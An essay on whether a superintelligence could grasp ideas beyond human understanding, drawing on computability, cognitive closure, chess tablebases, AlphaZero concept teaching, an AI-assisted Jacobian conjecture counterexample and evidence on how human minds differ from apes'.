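Turing proved that a universal machine exists, but there is no equivalent theorem for a universal learner. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a simple argument against the most ambitious version of such a learner. For any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and always predicts the next digit, a second program can run the first at every step and write down the opposite of its prediction. A computer can generate the resulting sequence easily, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however much of the sequence it sees.

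If human minds are programs, there are sequences like this for them too. A superintelligence that could simulate a human predictor could easily predict that predictor's sequence, although it would have such a sequence of its own. DragonGod can fairly reply that these sequences are contrived and that the claim covers only useful, real-world domains. But then whether humans are universal depends on what the useful part of the world is like, and we cannot settle that with computation theory.

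A commenter on Ruthenis's essay drew a different conclusion from the fact that even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. If the threshold for general intelligence is equally low, many animals and some of the neural networks of the 1990s may have crossed it already. The knowledge that humans gradually accumulated through language and culture would then explain why they have become so capable. Ruthenis replied that language would be useless to a creature whose planning could not handle new concepts.

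Ruthenis also argued that if humans were not fully general, the world would look stranger. For example, people would see octopuses carry out successful plans that nobody could make sense of. The commenter answered that animals and the universe did baffle people at first, and that people came to understand them through long, cumulative work. The two did not settle the matter, and Ruthenis suggested that further progress would need mathematical models and tests. The octopus argument has some merit, since human science has worked far outside the conditions in which brains evolved. But people are most likely to have noticed the regularities they are able to notice, so we would expect this success whether or not there are others they would miss.

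### Where universality would begin

If a mind is either universal or not, there has to be a point at which it becomes universal. Patel tried to get Deutsch to say where that point is. Patel said that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, which meant they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, or could have devised the quantum algorithm named after Deutsch.

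Deutsch answered that they could, if they acquired the necessary background. He accepted that some people have brain damage so severe that they cannot do what an ape can do, and that their hardware would need repair. But he was certain that a difficulty affecting nearly a quarter of the population is caused by software, meaning the ideas, interests and culture a person has picked up. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

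Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which he said was the same as the correlation between one person's scores on different days. Inherited hardware explains this easily. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unnoticed trait that leads adults to treat them alike, perhaps at a particular age. Patel replied that researchers would first have to find a trait they had all missed but that parents in different families reliably respond to.

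Patel has the stronger argument in this exchange, but heritable IQ does not refute universality. Two computers can run the same programs even if one has a faster chip, and people could differ in the same way for genetic reasons. Deutsch could have accepted inherited differences in speed and memory and kept his main thesis. He would then have to say that a person who cannot add up a deposit slip after years of schooling could master quantum computing with enough time. Nobody can test that, because the learning might take many lifetimes.

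The alternative is that some healthy adults are not universal explainers, which would put the boundary inside the normal human range. Sharp boundaries of this kind exist in computing, where removing one instruction can stop a machine from being universal. But Deutsch told Patel that people just above and just below the line differ very little. If the ability to explain declines gradually toward the bottom of the human range, it might also keep increasing beyond the top, and a superintelligence could have more of it than any human.

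DragonGod's version avoids some of this problem because it is about civilisation as a whole, so it requires only some people to be universal learners. It still needs a reason to think that the most able humans are universal learners, when they might just be the best learners evolution has produced so far.

Patel also asked about a cat that has never seen another cat open a door, but climbs onto a worktop and jumps onto the handle. This looks like forming a theory and testing it, and if cats have limited creativity, humans may have more but still limited creativity. Deutsch denies that the cat is creative. He thinks its genes contain a sophisticated program for moving through unfamiliar surroundings, and that the program for jumping onto branches also works on door handles. Patel was not persuaded, and mainly objects in the essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022) that the theory cannot explain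 why some animals are clever and some humans are not.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about the same issue. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. As one example, he said humans are terrible at chess compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

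Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it has to learn, but said that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines. He also found it remarkable that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

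LeCun developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a paper with three co-authors. They argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only compared with other humans, since writing a program that beats him is no longer very difficult. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and say it would make little difference if they were, because with finite time, memory and attention people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

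Others accept humans as a starting point. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, describes a case for treating humans as clear examples of general intelligence and pocket calculators as clear examples of things lacking it, even if nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies.

Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is over terminology. They agree that finite minds specialise and that humans play worse chess than machines. But Hassabis is talking about what is possible in principle, while LeCun is talking about what people can do with the time and memory they have. For example, a person with unlimited time and paper could work through a chess program's search by hand and play the same moves, so the machine is better in practice but not in principle. Hassabis's claim goes too far if he means that one system could learn every computable pattern from examples, since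 Putnam's argument rules that out.

The point about the vast number of possible problems is correct, but it applies to AI as well. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer to every combination of 300 yes-or-no inputs has to cover about 10⁹⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most such rules have no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so no physical mind, human or artificial, could store one. A superintelligence could therefore also solve only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues think that many important tasks are beyond humans and that AI could do them. Their examples of human limits include echolocation and chess at the level of the best programs. But people can already locate objects with sonar, and with unlimited time they could work through a chess program's calculations by hand, so neither task is beyond humans in principle.

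## Whether some ideas would stay beyond human understanding

Even if a person could carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking on paper, they might never grasp some of its ideas. This would be cognitive closure. In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a type of mind as closed to a theory, or to a property of the world, if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that theory or property. A dog's mind, for example, is closed to electrons. McGinn thinks that humans are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, and to the answers to other old questions about the self, meaning and free will. He thinks these matters have ordinary scientific explanations, but that human minds have the wrong structure to reach them. The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a similar distinction between problems, which people have not solved but could, and mysteries, which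 they can never solve.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set three conditions for claiming that something is beyond human understanding. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind itself. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe does not count, because any observer in our position would share it, however intelligent. Second, the obstacle must be one of principle, not a lack of time, money or interest. Third, it must be complete, so that humans could never produce a true theory of the matter.

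Closure is the claim that humans can't understand some ideas. Humans and a superintelligence would differ in this respect only if the superintelligence could understand at least some of those ideas.

### The argument from biology

Every other species has limits to its understanding that it cannot see. A dog does not know about electrons, and it doesn't know that it is missing anything. Human brains evolved from the brains of other animals and were selected for much the same tasks, such as finding food and mates, rather than for understanding the whole universe. It would therefore be surprising if humans had no such limits. People's failure to notice any is not evidence against them, because a dog doesn't notice its limits either.

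The comparison with other species makes it plausible that humans have limits, but it does not identify any. It is also weaker than it looks, because no other species does science. People came to understand electrons and curved spacetime, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for either.

McGinn also proposes a cause for this limit. He suggests that people understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and that consciousness is not related to the parts of the brain in this way. This is speculative, but it is the kind of explanation that Deutsch says is missing from claims about such limits.

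Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn's evidence is mostly bafflement. He describes how strange it seems that grey matter should give rise to experience, but he hardly discusses neurons or research on them. They distinguish psychological closure, where people can never intuitively grasp a theory, from representational closure, where they can never produce the true theory. McGinn argues for psychological closure but concludes that there is representational closure.

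People can use a theory that they don't find intuitive. Physicists use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe accurately how particles behave, though hardly anyone finds it intuitive that a particle can, in a sense, be in two places at once. Intuition is also a poor guide to truth, since Ptolemy's astronomy made sense to people but was false. And intuitions can change. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill a person.

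The distinction answers McGinn well, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about superintelligence. Vlerick and Boudry allow that people might possess a true theory and never grasp it. If a superintelligence did grasp it, there would be a gap in understanding between the superintelligence and people.

### How far tools can extend a mind

Another reply is that scientists don't rely on their brains alone. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) connects the question with the "extended mind", the idea that tools can form part of a person's thinking. The limits of an unaided mind may not apply to a person with tools. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but schoolchildren can do it on paper with the right notation. Telescopes extend the senses, and collaboration lets a group complete work that no member could finish alone.

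Tools that extend human thinking, such as graphs and notation, may also have limits. They help by turning something people cannot handle into something they can. A graph, for example, turns a table of numbers into a shape, but someone still has to interpret the shape. Notation also cannot help with an idea that someone must hold in mind all at once. A notebook does not extend a dog's mind, because using one takes abilities the dog lacks.

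Collaboration has a similar weakness. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred mathematicians, none of whom could have completed it alone. But if understanding the whole proof means holding it together in one mind, adding authors does not produce anyone who understands it.

An AI that explains things is also a tool, and perhaps the most powerful one. It would extend human understanding if people came to grasp an idea themselves, but if they only received the AI's answers, the idea would still be beyond them.

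### Following, seeing why and finding

People use "understand" to mean several different things, as a simple example shows. The first n odd numbers always add up to n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. A student can **follow** a proof of this by checking that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², which means that adding the next odd number always gives the next square, but may still have no sense of what is going on.

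The student can see why the result is true by drawing the squares as grids of dots. Turning a 3-by-3 grid into a 4-by-4 one takes an L-shaped border of seven dots, and each new border needs two more dots than the last. But somebody first had to find the result, either by noticing the pattern or by thinking of drawing the grids.

Computers can now follow a proof on people's behalf, since proof-checking programs verify each line of a suitably written proof. Cognitive closure is mainly about whether people can see why a result is true. If they cannot find the result themselves but can see why it is true once someone shows them, there may be a gap in practice but not in understanding.

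### Chess endings that nobody can explain

An endgame tablebase is a complete record of perfect play in chess positions with only a few pieces left. To build one, a program lists every position with those pieces and marks the checkmates. It then works backwards, marking the positions from which a player can give mate in one move, then those from which the opponent cannot avoid mate on the next move, and so on. When no more positions qualify, the ones still unmarked are draws.

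ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, by the company's co-founder Frederic Friedel, describes how strong players fared against these tables. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson built one for king and queen against king and rook, an ending with about 1.9 million positions and wins of at most 31 moves. Top players, including the former US champion Walter Browne, thought the ending was easy but failed to win against the computer's perfect defence. Peter Leko, then a 14-year-old prodigy staying at Friedel's house, also failed at first, but he worked out a winning method in his head that night and played it flawlessly the next morning.

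In a six-piece ending, however, Garry Kasparov and four leading analysts could not see even the direction of progress. Friedel visited them while Kasparov was preparing for a world championship and showed them two positions from the middle of a 200-move win, separated by eight exact moves for White. He asked only which position came first. After a few minutes they laughed and told him that it was impossible to say. A few minutes is a short test, though, and Leko needed a night for a far simpler ending.

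Experts have still learned a good deal from tablebases. In 1851, two analysts proposed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops with a particular defence. The tables showed that the bishops generally win, although it can take 78 moves. The grandmaster John Nunn has written three books based on detailed study of the tables. But nobody has explained the longest wins. With seven pieces, one forced mate takes 549 moves, and a search of eight-piece endings without pawns found a win that takes 584 moves to reach a simpler winning position, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*.

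These endings seem beyond human understanding, perhaps because they contain no idea to understand. People understand the procedure that built the table, so in that sense they know exactly why each move is right. They lack a reason much shorter than the table itself, such as "drive the king towards the corner". If no such reason exists, a superintelligence could not see it either. It would have to look up the answer, as anyone with a laptop can, or calculate it.

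The endings would be a real case of closure if they contain patterns too large for a human mind but usable by a bigger one. One test would be to look for a compact program that plays them perfectly and quickly, without the table or a long search. Such a program would have captured some pattern in the endings, and people could then try to learn it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that the program uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

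They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass to another player, who can then use it to solve a new problem. To find concepts, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with sequences it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a pattern of activity in its neural network that was consistently stronger along the preferred sequence. The search favoured patterns that involved fewer parts of the network.

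Many of the candidate concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually disagreed with the final version about the best move in positions involving it. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and used others to test whether it had learned the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check the rest for novelty, they ran both AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept if the network's activity on AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than its activity on the human games, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

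The four grandmasters in the study had all held world championship titles. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts at any stage.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
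| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a world-class grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. The sacrifice worked only because the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king. Once someone points this out, a keen amateur can see why AlphaZero's first bishop move was right, even though the grandmaster missed it.

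The results are encouraging, but they come from only four people, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though the researchers think experienced players are less likely to do this. The researchers tested for a similar effect in the AI student by training it on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. They did not run the same comparison with the grandmasters, so some of the human improvement could have come from general practice.

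An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that humans lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That conclusion is too broad, because the filter kept only concepts that another player could learn from a small set of examples, so the experiment could not reveal an idea that humans are unable to learn. The experiment does show that, after a short lesson, people could start using some ideas that players had missed in centuries of play. Even then, the grandmasters got about half of the new puzzles wrong.

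### The Jacobian counterexample

A mathematical discovery from July 2026 offers a clearer test, because mathematicians explained in public what they could and could not understand about it. A polynomial map takes in several numbers and returns equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each input. Where the determinant is not zero, inputs that are very close together never share an output, so the map is reversible nearby. The Jacobian conjecture, proposed in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are.

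Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false, having used the company's language model Fable 5, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u &= (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
v &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
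w &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}
$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can handle fractions can check the shared output. For example, the last line for the second input gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A student who knows some calculus can check the determinant. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the example with the proof checker Isabelle, and others published checks on 20 July, the day of the announcement.

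The result was therefore easy to follow, but following it did not explain why the construction works. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that in this form the construction looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant of a map like this would normally contain more than a thousand terms that vary with the input, and all of them have to cancel. A map of this size has far fewer coefficients to adjust, so Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find one that worked.

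A geometric explanation already existed by the time Tao's post appeared, the day after the announcement. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial, such as z + 2w, by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors. Any of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. Three different inputs therefore give the same cubic, which is why the counterexample sends three points to the same point.

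The multiplication is still reversible nearby. A small change to the input moves the roots of the cubic only slightly. If the root of the linear factor is separate from the other two, it stays separate, so one can tell which root belongs to which factor. Tao adds an equation that keeps that root separate from the others and also rules out doubling one factor and halving the other.

The remaining task is to reduce this to three inputs and three outputs. Tao restricts the cubics to a three-dimensional slice. The matching inputs then form a three-dimensional shape inside a five-dimensional space, and the shape doesn't look like ordinary three-dimensional space. But for one type of slice, a change of variables shows that the shape is ordinary space, and writing the multiplication in the new variables gives essentially the original counterexample. Tao proves this by calculation but does not have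 "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it, so he can see why most of the construction works but can only follow the calculation for the rest.

In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen look for a different kind of explanation. They use simple properties to explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula, but leave the reason for their coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients, but only through the step he finds miraculous. An explanation can satisfy one mathematician and leave another wanting more, so understanding why something is true is partly a matter of degree.

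The counterexample is good evidence of a practical gap in finding results, because mathematicians had missed it for 87 years even though its main ingredient is multiplying polynomials. It is also evidence against a gap in understanding in this case, because people understood most of it within a day. They had some help from AI, since Tao says he used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

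Other AI discoveries may be harder to understand. A counterexample can be very short, and this one fits on three lines, but a proof that takes thousands of pages might not reduce to a few familiar ideas. Fable also learned from human mathematics, so its discoveries may be closer to human ideas than a superintelligence's would be.

### A limit of minds or a shortage of time

Mathematicians and computer scientists can now publish results they do not understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 partly for this reason. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The two previous conferences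 each drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

These rules are evidence that people can now produce results without understanding them, but not evidence of cognitive closure. An author who cannot explain a paper may not have spent long enough on it, and the video requirement makes sense only if the committee expects authors to be able to understand their results when they try.

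To find out whether an idea is beyond human understanding or just takes a long time to understand, researchers would have to see whether more time helps. Leko needed a night to master the queen against the rook, and mathematicians needed about a day to understand most of the Jacobian counterexample. The longest chess endings have gone unexplained for decades, but few people have had much reason to study them, and there may be no explanation to find. None of these three cases comes close to what would be stronger evidence of closure: a result that an AI could explain to other AIs so that they could solve new problems, but that the best human specialists still could not use after the AI had taught them for years.

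Even if people were able to understand every result, they might never have enough time to do so. Suppose researchers in a field can digest 800 results a year and AI systems produce 1,600. After ten years, there would be 8,000 results that nobody had understood. If the AI systems doubled their output every year and people did not speed up, the share of results that anyone understood would fall towards zero.

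## What the step from apes to humans shows

People have spent years teaching language to apes, and the results look far more like a gap in understanding than anything yet seen between humans and AI. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) reports that apes with more than four years of training still produce utterances averaging about 1.6 words. That is roughly the level of a two-year-old child. Both sides of the superintelligence debate cite humans and other apes because they are the only known case of one general intelligence far surpassing another.

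Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains but similar in design, yet only humans do science. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap "clear and qualitative" and take the view that another such jump can happen.

On the other view, humans crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a short online essay, points out that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and quite often get killed by them. If the more intelligent species always came to dominate, chimpanzees would dominate the forest. The essay infers that humans dominate because a qualitative divide separates them from all other animals, and it leaves open whether there is another divide above humans. One commenter argues that there cannot be, because a species either accumulates knowledge over generations or does not, so an AI could only accumulate it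 faster. Deutsch's all-or-nothing universality would also rule out a higher kind of mind.

### Degree or kind in the minds of living animals

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". Many researchers who study animal minds still agree. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli disagree in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They accept that animals are good at learning how things look and which events tend to follow others, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think the same ability lets people reason about hidden causes and other people's thoughts.

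Some animals pass tests that seem to require this ability. In one test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If the first pair is mixed, it has to choose CD instead. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any idea of sameness, by picking the pair that looks about as varied as the first.

They cite an experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues that supports this explanation. Two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The researchers then cut the sample display to two icons, which barely affected the people's performance. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were identical, but fell to chance when they differed. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains the pattern. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of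 4 bits, two different icons have only 1 bit, and any number of identical icons has 0. A baboon judging variety could therefore easily mistake two different icons for a matching pair.

The experiment shows how two baboons solved one task, but not that animals cannot solve it another way. Cantlon and Piantadosi list cases that are harder to dismiss. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can compare relations that untrained chimpanzees usually cannot, perhaps because a token, like a word, represents a whole relation as a single item. Crows and their relatives also pass simple versions of these tests.

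*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a commentary on Penn and colleagues, offers a different reason for the apparent discontinuity: all of our closest relatives are extinct. If Neanderthals and earlier hominids were still alive, the progression from apes to humans might look fairly gradual. This matters for AI because a wide gap between two living species does not mean that the gap opened suddenly. Penn and colleagues agree that evolution must have bridged the gap. They describe it as a difference in the degree to which minds approximate a system of symbols, and in their reply to critics they conclude that their view is closer to Darwin's than the views of many of their contemporaries are.

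*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) questions whether human intelligence is so exceptional, partly because even microbes sense changes around them and coordinate their responses. This supports the view that minds evolved continuously from simpler abilities. But it is little evidence about the size of the gap between humans and other species, since microbes are no closer than chimpanzees to doing science.

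### A scaled-up primate brain

If human brains had a new component or were built by new rules, the gap between apes and humans might have a special cause that would not recur. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for such a difference by counting brain cells. She turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, so that a small sample represents the whole. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and is what we would expect of a primate brain of its size.

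Primate brains grow less than rodent brains do as they gain neurons. When one rodent species has ten times as many neurons as another, its brain is about 35 times larger, but a primate brain with ten times the neurons is only about ten times larger. This helps explain why a chimpanzee is more capable than a cow, although both have brains of about 400 grams. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees, about a third of the human number, and 33 billion for gorillas.

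Elephants have more neurons than humans, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that 97.5% of an elephant's 257 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only about 5.6 billion. The human cortex has about 16 billion, twice as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, and Herculano-Houzel thinks this number accounts for human abilities.

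Whales may be an exception. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* estimates, from cell counts in thin slices, that the long-finned pilot whale's cortex has 37.2 billion neurons. Slice counts gave about 13 billion for the minke whale, but *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion using the soup method. The blog post *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage" in the Cerebral Cortex?* (2026) explains that the minke slice count may be too high because the researchers examined only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, while neuron density varies a lot from place to place. But the lower figure comes from a single whale, and nobody has yet published a reliable soup count for a pilot whale. If the high figure for pilot whales is right, the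 number of cortical neurons alone cannot explain why only humans build rockets.

Even the human neuron count is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that the usual figure of 86 billion is based on four men's brains, which support an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Five older women's brains gave an average between 61 and 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure. But across the whole disputed range, humans have two to four times as many neurons as the estimate for chimpanzees.

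A two- to fourfold increase is small beside the difference in what the two species have achieved. Similarly, *The prefrontal cortex* (2023), a review of research on the front part of the brain, reports that this region's functions form a continuum from monkeys to humans, but that their abilities and achievements are strikingly different. The anatomy therefore favours the view that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects, though it does not explain how.

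### How more capacity can produce a new ability

Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute human intelligence to a general increase in information capacity, the amount of information a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They reject what they call silver-bullet theories, which explain human intelligence by one special adaptation, such as grammar or the ability to reason about other minds. Humans outperform other primates at almost everything, including simple memory tasks that have nothing to do with language or social life.

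One example is a puzzle in which an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food by tipping over the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five took about 203 trials, and six-year-olds about 96. No species evolved to solve this puzzle, so the results suggest a difference in general learning. However, children old enough to talk have words for "same" and "different", so some of their advantage may come from language.

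A little more memory can let a learner find a new type of pattern. A learner that can hold only three items in mind sees the sequence ABAB as ABA or BAB, and neither shows that AB repeats. A learner that can hold four items can find the rule "repeat AB" and apply it to sequences of any length. In a computer model, Cantlon and Piantadosi found that a learner with room for fewer than four or five items could discover hardly any rules. For such short sequences, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so the learner could only memorise them. Analogies also have four terms, as in the example of the bird and the dog.

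They also cite a theorem from computer science that a computer whose memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. This argument is weaker than it looks, because neither a human brain's memory nor a chimpanzee's grows with its input.

Better evidence comes from a study of a two-year-old child and an eight-year-old bonobo, both raised around spoken English and a keyboard of symbols. Both could follow spoken requests they had never heard before, and the bonobo could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water". It had trouble with requests like "give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which contain more items to remember. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The study covered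 only one child and one bonobo, but the bonobo had trouble with longer sentences rather than with word order, as the theory predicts.

Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that "differences in degree yield differences in kind". If they are right, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is one of both degree and kind. A chimpanzee has less of something that humans also have, so it never learns some patterns.

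The theory gives no reason for this to stop at human level. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for people to comprehend, and most readers struggle with even a short sentence like "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". But people, unlike bonobos, can work out on paper that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator and the senator laughed. A mind with several times human capacity would find many patterns sooner than people do. It would differ from humans as humans differ from apes only if there were patterns that people could not break into smaller pieces and study on paper. The model has a threshold at four or five items, and nobody has identified a higher one.

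### How much culture explains

Humans without culture are not very impressive. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that human brilliance comes from communities that share information across generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) makes the same case and plays down innate brainpower and raw computing capacity. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives examples from Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. European explorers died where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers did not know the local techniques. Some societies that became small and isolated lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. Most people can learn arithmetic, but few would have invented Arabic numerals.

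Culture can also have a threshold. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on whether AI progress will be sudden, cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. Suppose each generation has probability *p* of copying a skill correctly from the last. The skill then survives for an average of about

$$
\frac{1}{1-p}
$$

generations, which is 10 if *p* is 90%, 20 if it is 95% and 100 if it is 99%. A small improvement in copying therefore gives later generations much longer to improve a skill before someone loses it. Once a species invents or improves skills faster than it loses them, its knowledge starts to grow.

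The timing of human achievements supports Henrich. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analyses sequences of signs made by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. By a statistical measure, the sequences could carry about as much information as the earliest proto-cuneiform, the forerunner of writing that people in Mesopotamia used some 35,000 years later. Nobody knows what the signs actually encoded, but the result suggests that people had the mental capacity for something like writing long before any society developed it. Most of the difference between hunter-gatherer bands and societies with space programmes arose without a comparable change in the brain.

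It is less clear that culture explains the difference between a human mind and a chimpanzee's. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but much better on social learning. Many people take this to mean that humans are mainly better at learning from one another. But Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that apes can do anything a child can until the child is about three, and that children then do better at everything. If so, two and a half is too young to test for the difference. The bonobo had also spent years longer around human language than the child it was compared with, yet its utterances stayed much shorter.

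The step from apes to humans probably required both greater mental capacity and culture. A larger brain would have let early humans copy complicated skills accurately enough for knowledge to build up, and the knowledge then grew on its own. If so, the step combined an increase in capacity, which could happen again, with the start of cumulative culture, which has already happened. An AI that outdid humans only at accumulating knowledge would repeat less of that step than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

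### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden jumps

The ape precedent also bears on whether AI will improve gradually or in a leap. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* sets out the usual case for a leap. Our ancestors were once no more capable than chimpanzees, but within a short time by geological standards, their descendants had language, art and science and dominated the world. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a small improvement in a mind's design can greatly increase its abilities. He has also argued that it did not take ever more natural selection to turn an ape's mind into a human one, so improvements to the brain were not bringing diminishing returns. If AI is similar, a modest improvement by developers could suddenly make their system far more capable.

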